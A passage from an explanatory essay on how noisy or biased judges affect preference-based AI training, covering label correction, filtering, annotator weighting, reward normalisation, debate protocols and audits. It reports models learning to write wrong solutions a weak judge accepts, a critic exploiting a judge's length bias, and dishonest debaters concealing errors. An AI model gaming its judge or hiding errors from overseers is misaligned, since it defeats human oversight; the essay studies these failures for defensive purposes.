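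4. The program works out from the answers so far how often the judge could separate clips at each distance.
5. It draws new pairs at random, favouring distances at which clear answers are common. From these, it picks the pairs on which the reward models disagree most.
6. The judge answers, the program updates the map and the reward model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The paper compares this method with selection by disagreement alone, using human judges on the walking task. The judges' labels matched the hidden score 87 percent of the time with the new method and 67 percent with the old one. Robots trained with the new method scored 421, compared with 266 for the old one. People could tell the two options apart in 63 percent of the pairs chosen by the new method and 53 percent of those chosen by the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

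The test was small, with three runs of 100 questions for each method, and the paper's authors were the judges. Higher label accuracy is also expected when the questions are easier. The robots' scores are better evidence that the answers were more useful, though the score of 421 is far below the 796 the same method reached with 200 answers from the simulated judge.

When the program asked only about the pairs it rated clearest, success with a simulated judge fell from 78 to 61 percent on the dial and from 68 to 49 percent on sweeping. According to the paper, this happened because the chosen pairs were too similar to each other. Metcalf and colleagues' robots also learned to walk much less well from the pairs with the highest agreement than from random pairs.

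The method could also go wrong if judges skip pairs for reasons other than similarity. If a judge presses "too similar" whenever both clips are hopeless, the network will place very different failures close together, and the program will stop asking which failure is worse.

### Softening labels and correcting for flips

Even well-chosen questions get some wrong answers. The simplest remedy is to soften every label, as in the label smoothing that B-Pref tested. If ε is the assumed share of flipped answers, and L(A) and L(B) are the ordinary penalties for a label of A or B, the penalty for a recorded "A" becomes:

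softened penalty = (1 − ε) × L(A) + ε × L(B)

With ε at 0.1, this penalty stops pushing two scores apart once they differ by 2.2, which limits the damage from a single wrong answer. But softening doesn't undo the flips. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change a sign and rescale the result:

corrected penalty = ((1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the right answer in 100 comparisons between A and B, but 10 of the answers are flipped. Ordinary training gives A a weight of 90 and B a weight of 10. Softening makes this worse, with 82 for A and 18 for B. The corrected penalty gives A 100 and B 0.

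The correction works on average, so it needs enough data for the flips to even out. The paper's theory implies that when a fraction ε of answers are flipped, a learner needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many answers as it would with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10 percent of answers are flipped and 25 times as many when 40 percent are.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a small language model trained to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected model's reviews scored 0.99, as high as with clean labels, while ordinary training reached 0.88 and training with softened labels reached 0.83. However, they had first removed every pair whose true scores differed by 0.1 or less, and real judges make many of their mistakes on such close pairs. They also gave the program the exact flip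 rate.

### Why one flip rate doesn't fit near-ties

A constant flip rate, ε, reasonably describes a judge who sometimes presses the wrong key, but it poorly describes near-tie mistakes, which the Bradley–Terry formula already covers. A designer who finds that 20 percent of answers are wrong and sets ε to 0.2 may be counting the near-tie mistakes twice.

A judge who follows the logistic curve exactly and never slips is wrong 20 percent of the time overall if the pairs are split evenly among the four gaps in the table. The last three columns give the gap that best fits a large number of this judge's answers.

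| True gap | Wrong answers | Ordinary training | Softened, ε = 0.2 | Corrected, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 0.57 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 12% | 2 | 0.99 | No limit |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4 | 1.32 | No limit |

Ordinary training gets every gap between scores right. Softening shrinks all the gaps, especially the widest. The correction inflates them, and when the true gap is 2 or more, it keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as training lasts. It does this because it assumes a fifth of the answers are flipped, but fewer than a fifth are wrong at those gaps, so it compensates for flips that never happened.

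The right ε for this judge is zero. For a judge who also slips, it is the rate of slips alone.

### Filtering out surprising answers

A program can look for answers that seem wrong. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer is more likely to be a mistake if a partly trained reward model still gives it a low probability. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this to sort answers during training. It keeps an answer if the model gives it a probability above a moving threshold, reverses it if the probability is below 1 in 1,000, and ignores anything in between.

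The threshold is lenient at first because the robot's behaviour keeps changing, and even a correct answer about something new can be far from the model's prediction. The model is also trained on the exploration reward beforehand, so its first decisions have some basis.

The table gives results with a simulated judge who reversed 30 percent of answers at random.

| Task | No remedy | Softened labels | Filter |
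|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 431 | 425 | 741 |
| Quadruped (score) | 125 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail (success) | 9% | 4% | 59% |

Individual runs varied widely around these averages, but the filter did best on every task, and softening made little difference. The filter still needed data, and with half as many answers its Walker score at the same error rate was 493.

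Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students from unrelated fields to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40 percent of their answers contradicted a reward formula written by experts. With the filter, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row after 100 answers, and it clearly outperformed a robot trained using PEBBLE without the filter.

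If 40 percent of the answers had been reversed at random, 100 answers would have been very little to learn from. Many of the contradictions may have been on close pairs, where mistakes do little harm, or the students may have had a sensible idea of a backflip that differed from the experts' formula.

This kind of filter catches slips much better than near-tie mistakes. At a gap of 0.5, a wrong answer has a penalty of 0.97 and a right one has a penalty of 0.47, so neither stands out. The filter can also remove correct answers. If most judges prefer a tidy program, and one judge notices that it deletes the user's files, that judge's answer will get a larger penalty than any slip on a close pair. The filter may then discard or reverse the most valuable answer in the data.

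### Giving some judges more weight

When several people judge the same pairs, a program can estimate how reliable each of them is, using a method the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. These estimates matter most when judges differ a lot in reliability, as in the earlier example of an expert who is right 90 percent of the time and two judges who are each right 60 percent. If each vote is weighted by the logarithm of the judge's odds of being right, the expert's vote has a weight of 2.2 and the other two have 0.4 each. The expert's vote then outweighs the other two combined, so accuracy stays at 90 percent instead of falling to 79 percent, as it would with a simple majority vote.

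Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to chatbot training. For each annotator, their program estimates how often that person answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. Nobody knows the true answers, so the program estimates them from the votes, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. It then uses those estimates to update everyone's reliability, and repeats both steps.

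The method then drops the pairs it classes as ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. It classes 29 percent of pairs as ties in MultiPref, the dataset with 227 annotators, and 32 percent in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Simple averaging gives 12 percent in both.

With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 35.6 to 38.3 percent after adjusting for length. Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates, since the win rate was 35.8 percent without them. Dropping the answers that annotators had marked as least confident raised it only to 36.1 percent. But on a harder set of questions, the method lowered the score of a Qwen model trained with the same basic method, DPO, from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

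Contested pairs still have a lot of influence in this system. The formula for the weight is:

weight = ½ × (tanh(agreement / λ) + 1)

Agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and λ sets how steeply the weight rises. Since tanh(0) is 0, an evenly split pair still has a weight of one-half if the program hasn't classed it as a tie. Huang and colleagues also tried using agreement itself as the weight, which would give evenly split pairs a weight of 0, but the trained model did worse. They suggest the smaller weights made training too weak overall. If so, a higher learning rate might have fixed it.

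The method also assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every pair with the same true answer. Apart from allowing for ties, it ignores how far apart the two options are in quality, so two equally skilled people can get different ratings if one of them judges closer pairs. It measures reliability by agreement with the other annotators, which means it will rate someone as unreliable for spotting errors that everyone else misses and give excellent ratings to a whole group that overrates long answers.

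The second dataset raises a more basic doubt, because it doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated all the answers listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They found consistent differences between these positions, but the answers in any one position may have come from different people.

### Should a learner skip the difficult pairs?

Some of the strongest evidence for discarding data comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a pair as difficult if a language model predicts the preference poorly, which doesn't necessarily mean a person would find the pair hard to judge. To measure difficulty, the researchers split the data in half, trained a model on one half and checked how badly it predicted the preferences in the other. They did this in both directions for three different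 splits and averaged the results. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty didn't depend only on one training run.

They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on only the easier pairs. On one dataset, keeping only the easier half raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5 to 28.9 percent, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5 to 25.3 percent. Nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, and the order of the pairs hardly mattered.

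Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs weren't simply mislabelled, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40 percent didn't help. This rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but the pairs could still be near-ties. If 55 percent of their labels were right, reversing them would make 45 percent right, and the labels would be close to useless either way.

Their own explanation is that the difficult pairs require distinctions the model is too small to learn. In a test with three sizes of Qwen model, the share of the data that was best to keep rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. This supports their explanation, though larger models might also be less affected by noisy labels.

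Training on the easier pairs also tended to make answers longer. A model that has learned to favor longer answers will often mispredict pairs where the judge picked the shorter one, so the filter may be removing some of the pairs that would have corrected this bias. After adjusting for length, the gains were smaller but still large (from 15.1 to 27.1 percent for Mistral).

The main argument against discarding close pairs is that doing so loses fine distinctions. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 4, 3 and 0, and the judge's choices follow the logistic curve. About 20 direct comparisons of A and B are enough to put A's estimated lead two standard errors above zero. If the designer instead compares A and B only with C, the same certainty takes about 630 comparisons in total, because A beats C 98 percent of the time and B beats C 95 percent of the time, and telling those rates apart takes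 a lot of data.

Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo may not show this loss. A small model's answers often differ from GPT-4 Turbo's in obvious ways, so a model can improve on this test without learning to tell two good answers apart. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiment, a system trained only on clear pairs was much worse at recognising ties than one also trained on ties.

The argument for keeping close pairs depends on the judge's mistakes on them being random. If judges favor the longer or more fluent answer in those pairs, training on more of them will strengthen that bias, and leaving them out could be better. A designer can check for length bias by measuring whether the longer answer wins more than half of the pairs that judges call nearly equal.

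Even then, the designer should keep the excluded pairs, because a pair that is too difficult for a 3-billion-parameter model may be useful to a larger one.

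## What an oversight signal should do when the judge cannot tell

If a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, that judge's choice should have little effect on what a system learns. Engineers say that a machine degrades gracefully if it gets gradually worse when a part fails, instead of breaking all at once. For comparisons, graceful degradation requires three things as the judge's ability to separate the options falls to zero:

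- The expected push on the learner, meaning the average change the answers make to its behaviour, also falls to zero.
- The push doesn't turn towards an irrelevant cue, such as length.
- Someone can see that the judge can no longer tell.

Suppose the judge picks the longer of two answers with this probability:

P(longer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k × gap + c)))

The judge's choice depends on k, the judge's sensitivity to the longer answer's lead in true value, and c, an undeserved bonus for length. As k falls to zero, only c affects the choice. If c is 0, the choices split evenly and, on average, don't push training toward longer or shorter answers. If c is 1, the longer answer wins 73 percent of the time, and training makes answers longer. A forced choice records only "A" or "B" in either case, so nobody can see from the record that the judge has stopped judging quality.

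### Four designs and 100 pairs

An invented set of 100 pairs shows how different designs meet these requirements. In 60 clear pairs, one answer is better by 3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and it is the longer one half the time. In 25 near-ties, the answers are good and equal. In the last 15 pairs, both answers are bad and the judge can't say which is worse. (Real both-bad pairs may have a clear ranking, as the two proofs about odd numbers do.)

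Three judges compare the pairs, and the first has no bias. The second uses length only as a tiebreaker, choosing the longer answer in three-quarters of the pairs that nothing else decides. The third mistakes length for quality and unknowingly adds a bonus of 1 to the longer answer in every pair. If there is a "tie" button, the first two judges press it on all 40 undecided pairs, and the designer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer. The third judge never presses it because they never feel undecided.

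The table shows the bonus that a reward model learns to give longer answers, averaged over many such sets.

| Design | No bias | Length as tiebreaker | Length mistaken for quality | Both-bad pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 0 of 15 |
| Labels softened by 10% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0 of 15 |
| Ties allowed | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 of 15 |
| Ties, plus "is the better one good enough?" | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 15 of 15 |

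Softening seems to halve the bias, but it also shrinks the learned gap on clear pairs from about 3 to less than 2. The length bonus is still a quarter to a third as large as a real difference in quality.

The tie button removes the tiebreaker bias completely. It also helps the unbiased judge, because that judge's 40 guesses average out over many sets but not within one. In a single set of 100 pairs, forced guesses typically leave a length bonus of about 0.3 in either direction, and allowing ties reduces it to about 0.13.

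Only the last design separates the 15 bad pairs from the 25 good ties, so it is the only one that lets someone act on the bad pairs. None of the four designs helps when a judge mistakes length for quality.

### When training leaves the system unchanged

What a weak signal does to a system also depends on how the system is trained. Chatbot training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the old policy, which here means the probabilities with which the chatbot gives each possible answer. With this penalty, the best new policy is:

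new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's strength. In the earlier sycophancy example, β had the opposite meaning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief, with the old policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

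If an uninformative judge gives every answer the same reward, exp(r / β) multiplies every probability equally and the chatbot's policy doesn't change. Softening the labels isn't a lasting remedy for bias, because the policy depends on the ratio of r to β. If softening shrinks every score by 40 percent, a designer who lowers β by 40 percent to speed up learning restores all of the bias.

Leaving the policy alone is safe only if the old policy was acceptable. A chatbot that gave useful tips in response to every question about burglary will keep giving them. Even with a good signal, training is difficult if acceptable answers are rare. For an answer's probability to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, its reward must exceed the others' by 9.2 times β, and no reward can raise the probability of an answer that the old policy never gives.

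Some training software also amplifies weak signals. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the system writes several answers to each question. The software subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Suppose four answers score 9, 5, 5 and 1. Their scores become 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Four nearly identical answers that score 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.99 get the same final scores, so a near-tie changes the system as much as a clear difference does.

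In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division raised a small Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent when the rewards came from a model trained on preferences. On maths problems automatically marked right or wrong, the division made little difference, because there was no noise to magnify. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in each training step doubles when the variance of the rewards halves.

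When nearly every answer to a question fails and a judge wrongly approves an occasional bad one, the mistake has an outsized effect. By the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a small improvement counts about five times as much on a question the system gets right 1 percent of the time as on one it gets right half the time. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case in which one person's vote can carry as much weight as the unanimous vote of 40 people.

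Letting weak signals stay weak can slow learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be very slow if it gives a system's answers similar scores. Dividing rewards by their spread speeds up learning when the rewards are reliable. A designer could keep the division for questions whose answers can be checked reliably and drop it where a person or a reward model has to judge.

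### What to ask for when every answer is bad

When every answer is bad, another comparison adds little because the system needs an example or a test from outside its own answers. The best source for that example or test depends on why the answers failed.

If an answer is nearly right, like the better of the two proofs about odd numbers, someone can correct it. A model learns much more from the corrected proof than from being told that the original beat a worse one. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) uses this approach for video descriptions. Annotators critique a description, and a model uses the critique to correct it. The critique has to be accurate, mention every error and explain how to fix each one. The paper finds that critiques in earlier work often didn't explain how to fix the errors.

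If nothing in the answer is worth keeping, a demonstration is better. For the burglary question, someone can write the refusal. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also uses demonstrations to teach reasoning, in place of a checker's verdicts. If two programs both crash, tests would show which is closer to working and when a later version succeeds. If the judge can't follow either of two medical answers, a doctor should judge them instead.

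All of these take more effort than pressing "A", so a designer needs a rule for when to use them. The rule could apply when the answer is "Neither is good enough" or when an AI judge is uncertain. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated only the items on which an AI rater's confidence was 62 percent or lower. This saves effort, but people never see the items on which the AI is confident and wrong.

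### Critics and debaters

A cheaper option is to help the existing judge. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer, or two AI systems can debate which answer is right while the judge listens. This help can show the judge a clear difference between answers that seemed nearly tied, but it can also mislead the judge.

The form of an AI's help affects how well people cope with its errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* found that fact-checkers who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted ones on the items the AI got wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two kinds of help for people reporting illegal content: a recommendation with an explanation, and "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right legal provision were about 11 times higher with evaluative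 help. People had the most trouble when the AI's suggestion was a near miss, the same difficulty that close pairs cause.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. They told people that an AI system was right most of the time, and tested two simple ways of helping them judge its answers. Neither had an overall advantage, though showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the system was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

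*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for debate with human judges. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, and accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

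The improvement is not very impressive, because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The debate group's accuracy began below 50 percent, so guessing would also have raised it. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and for a group that size 57.6 percent isn't reliably better than chance. Debate seems to have weakened false beliefs more clearly than it led people to the truth. Weighted voting by several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

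Style can also sway a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon and extra length moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

With AI judges, the results depend on which models are paired. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of them, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.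 Carro and colleagues also found mixed results, with debate raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show what happens when a system trains against that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour, so an even split gave a reward of one-half.

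| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the answer | 77.3% |

The critic's larger benefit was that it kept the judge accurate for much longer. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. But adding a critic can also introduce the bias it is meant to correct, and this one worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

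### Arguments that hinge on small differences

A dishonest debater can also hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't show what they are. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factors. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest opponent can't tell which, and loses if they challenge the wrong one.

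Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent only has to be suitably unsure. Their protocol has two AI systems, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
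4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In the example where one of ten claims is false, Bob can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is far off.

This protects against false arguments, but Bob can also defeat some true ones by casting slight doubt on many claims at once. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. (This is the corrected definition. An earlier version of the paper used a different one, which made its main theorem wrong.)

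In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The same definition gives the other values in the table. The last column, ρ³, shows roughly how the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows when each debate has three rounds.

| Argument | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A program is faulty because it fails one test | 1 | 1 |
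| 90% of studies support the drug | 2.25 | 11 |
| Two-thirds of studies support it | 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 50 | 125,000 |
| A proof is valid because all 50 steps are | 50 | 125,000 |

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses, or picks a claim to examine. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a random pick from those studies has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

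Nobody has measured how often real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. They suggest that a proof-checking program could handle mathematical claims instead. Many questions about chatbot answers probably fall between these two kinds. The case for one of two nearly equal answers is unstable, like a vote of 50 to 49, so the protocol would reject it, which does little harm. Rejection does more harm when an important true claim depends on every detail, such as a claim that a treatment plan contains no dangerous error. An argument that the plan contains one is much more stable, since it needs only one example.

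The protocol fails safely in these cases. When it can't distinguish a true argument from a false one, it rejects both, and the system gets no reward even if its argument was true.

### A judge who is confident and wrong

The designs so far mostly rely on the judge, or someone else, noticing a problem. A judge who is sure of a wrong answer won't press the tie button or call for an expert, and will give a strong preference, so the signal stays strong even though it no longer tracks quality.

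Training can create more cases where the judge cannot tell, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for human approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do alignment research, their mistakes will likewise be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tries to allow for a judge's confident mistakes in debates. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but nobody knows which ones. One debater argues for a claim, and the opponent may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. The claim wins only if the argument for it would survive that many mistakes.

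It is hard to decide which questions to count. A judge who is wrong on 1 percent of everyday questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones that debaters learn to ask. A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was to put far more resources into some questions, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time, and compare the results.

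### What audits can detect

Audits work on the same principle, because they check a judge on pairs about which the designer knows something the judge doesn't.

| Audit | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a known winner | Slips and carelessness | Trouble with pairs that nobody can settle |
| The same pair again, in reverse order | Guessing, or a habit of favouring the first answer | Any mistake the judge repeats |
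| An answer and a padded copy of it | A bias towards length | Cues that nobody thought to test |
| Answers with planted errors | Errors the judge overlooks | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends mixing in a few tens to a hundred questions with known answers. These should look like the rest, so that judges can't recognise them, and their answers must be certain. A judge who gets all 50 such questions right probably has a mistake rate below 6 percent on questions of that kind. But questions with certain answers are mostly clear pairs, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well the judge handles near-ties.

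Asking annotators the same question twice tests their consistency without an answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that checking annotators against their own earlier answers can work better than checking them against experts, especially when opinion is evenly split. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how repeated questions complement questions with a known answer. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were. They gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 checks, so they were evidently paying attention. But when they rated other pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact score for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases.

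In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges agreed with themselves 86 percent of the time but with one another only 76 percent. Averaging repeated verdicts didn't remove a preference for whichever answer came first.

Planting errors comes closest to testing for confident mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained deliberate errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) than when it was right (17 percent). An audit should check the judge's final answer, because a judge may notice an error and still not act on it.

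A designer can look for errors nobody thought to plant by sending a random sample of the judge's most confident verdicts to a slower, more expert panel. If 5 percent of those verdicts are wrong and the panel recognises every mistake, it will almost certainly find at least one in a sample of 100. If only 0.5 percent are wrong, the chance falls to 39 percent. The sample has to come from the system's current answers, because an audit from before training can't measure how well the judge handles mistakes the system has since learned to make.
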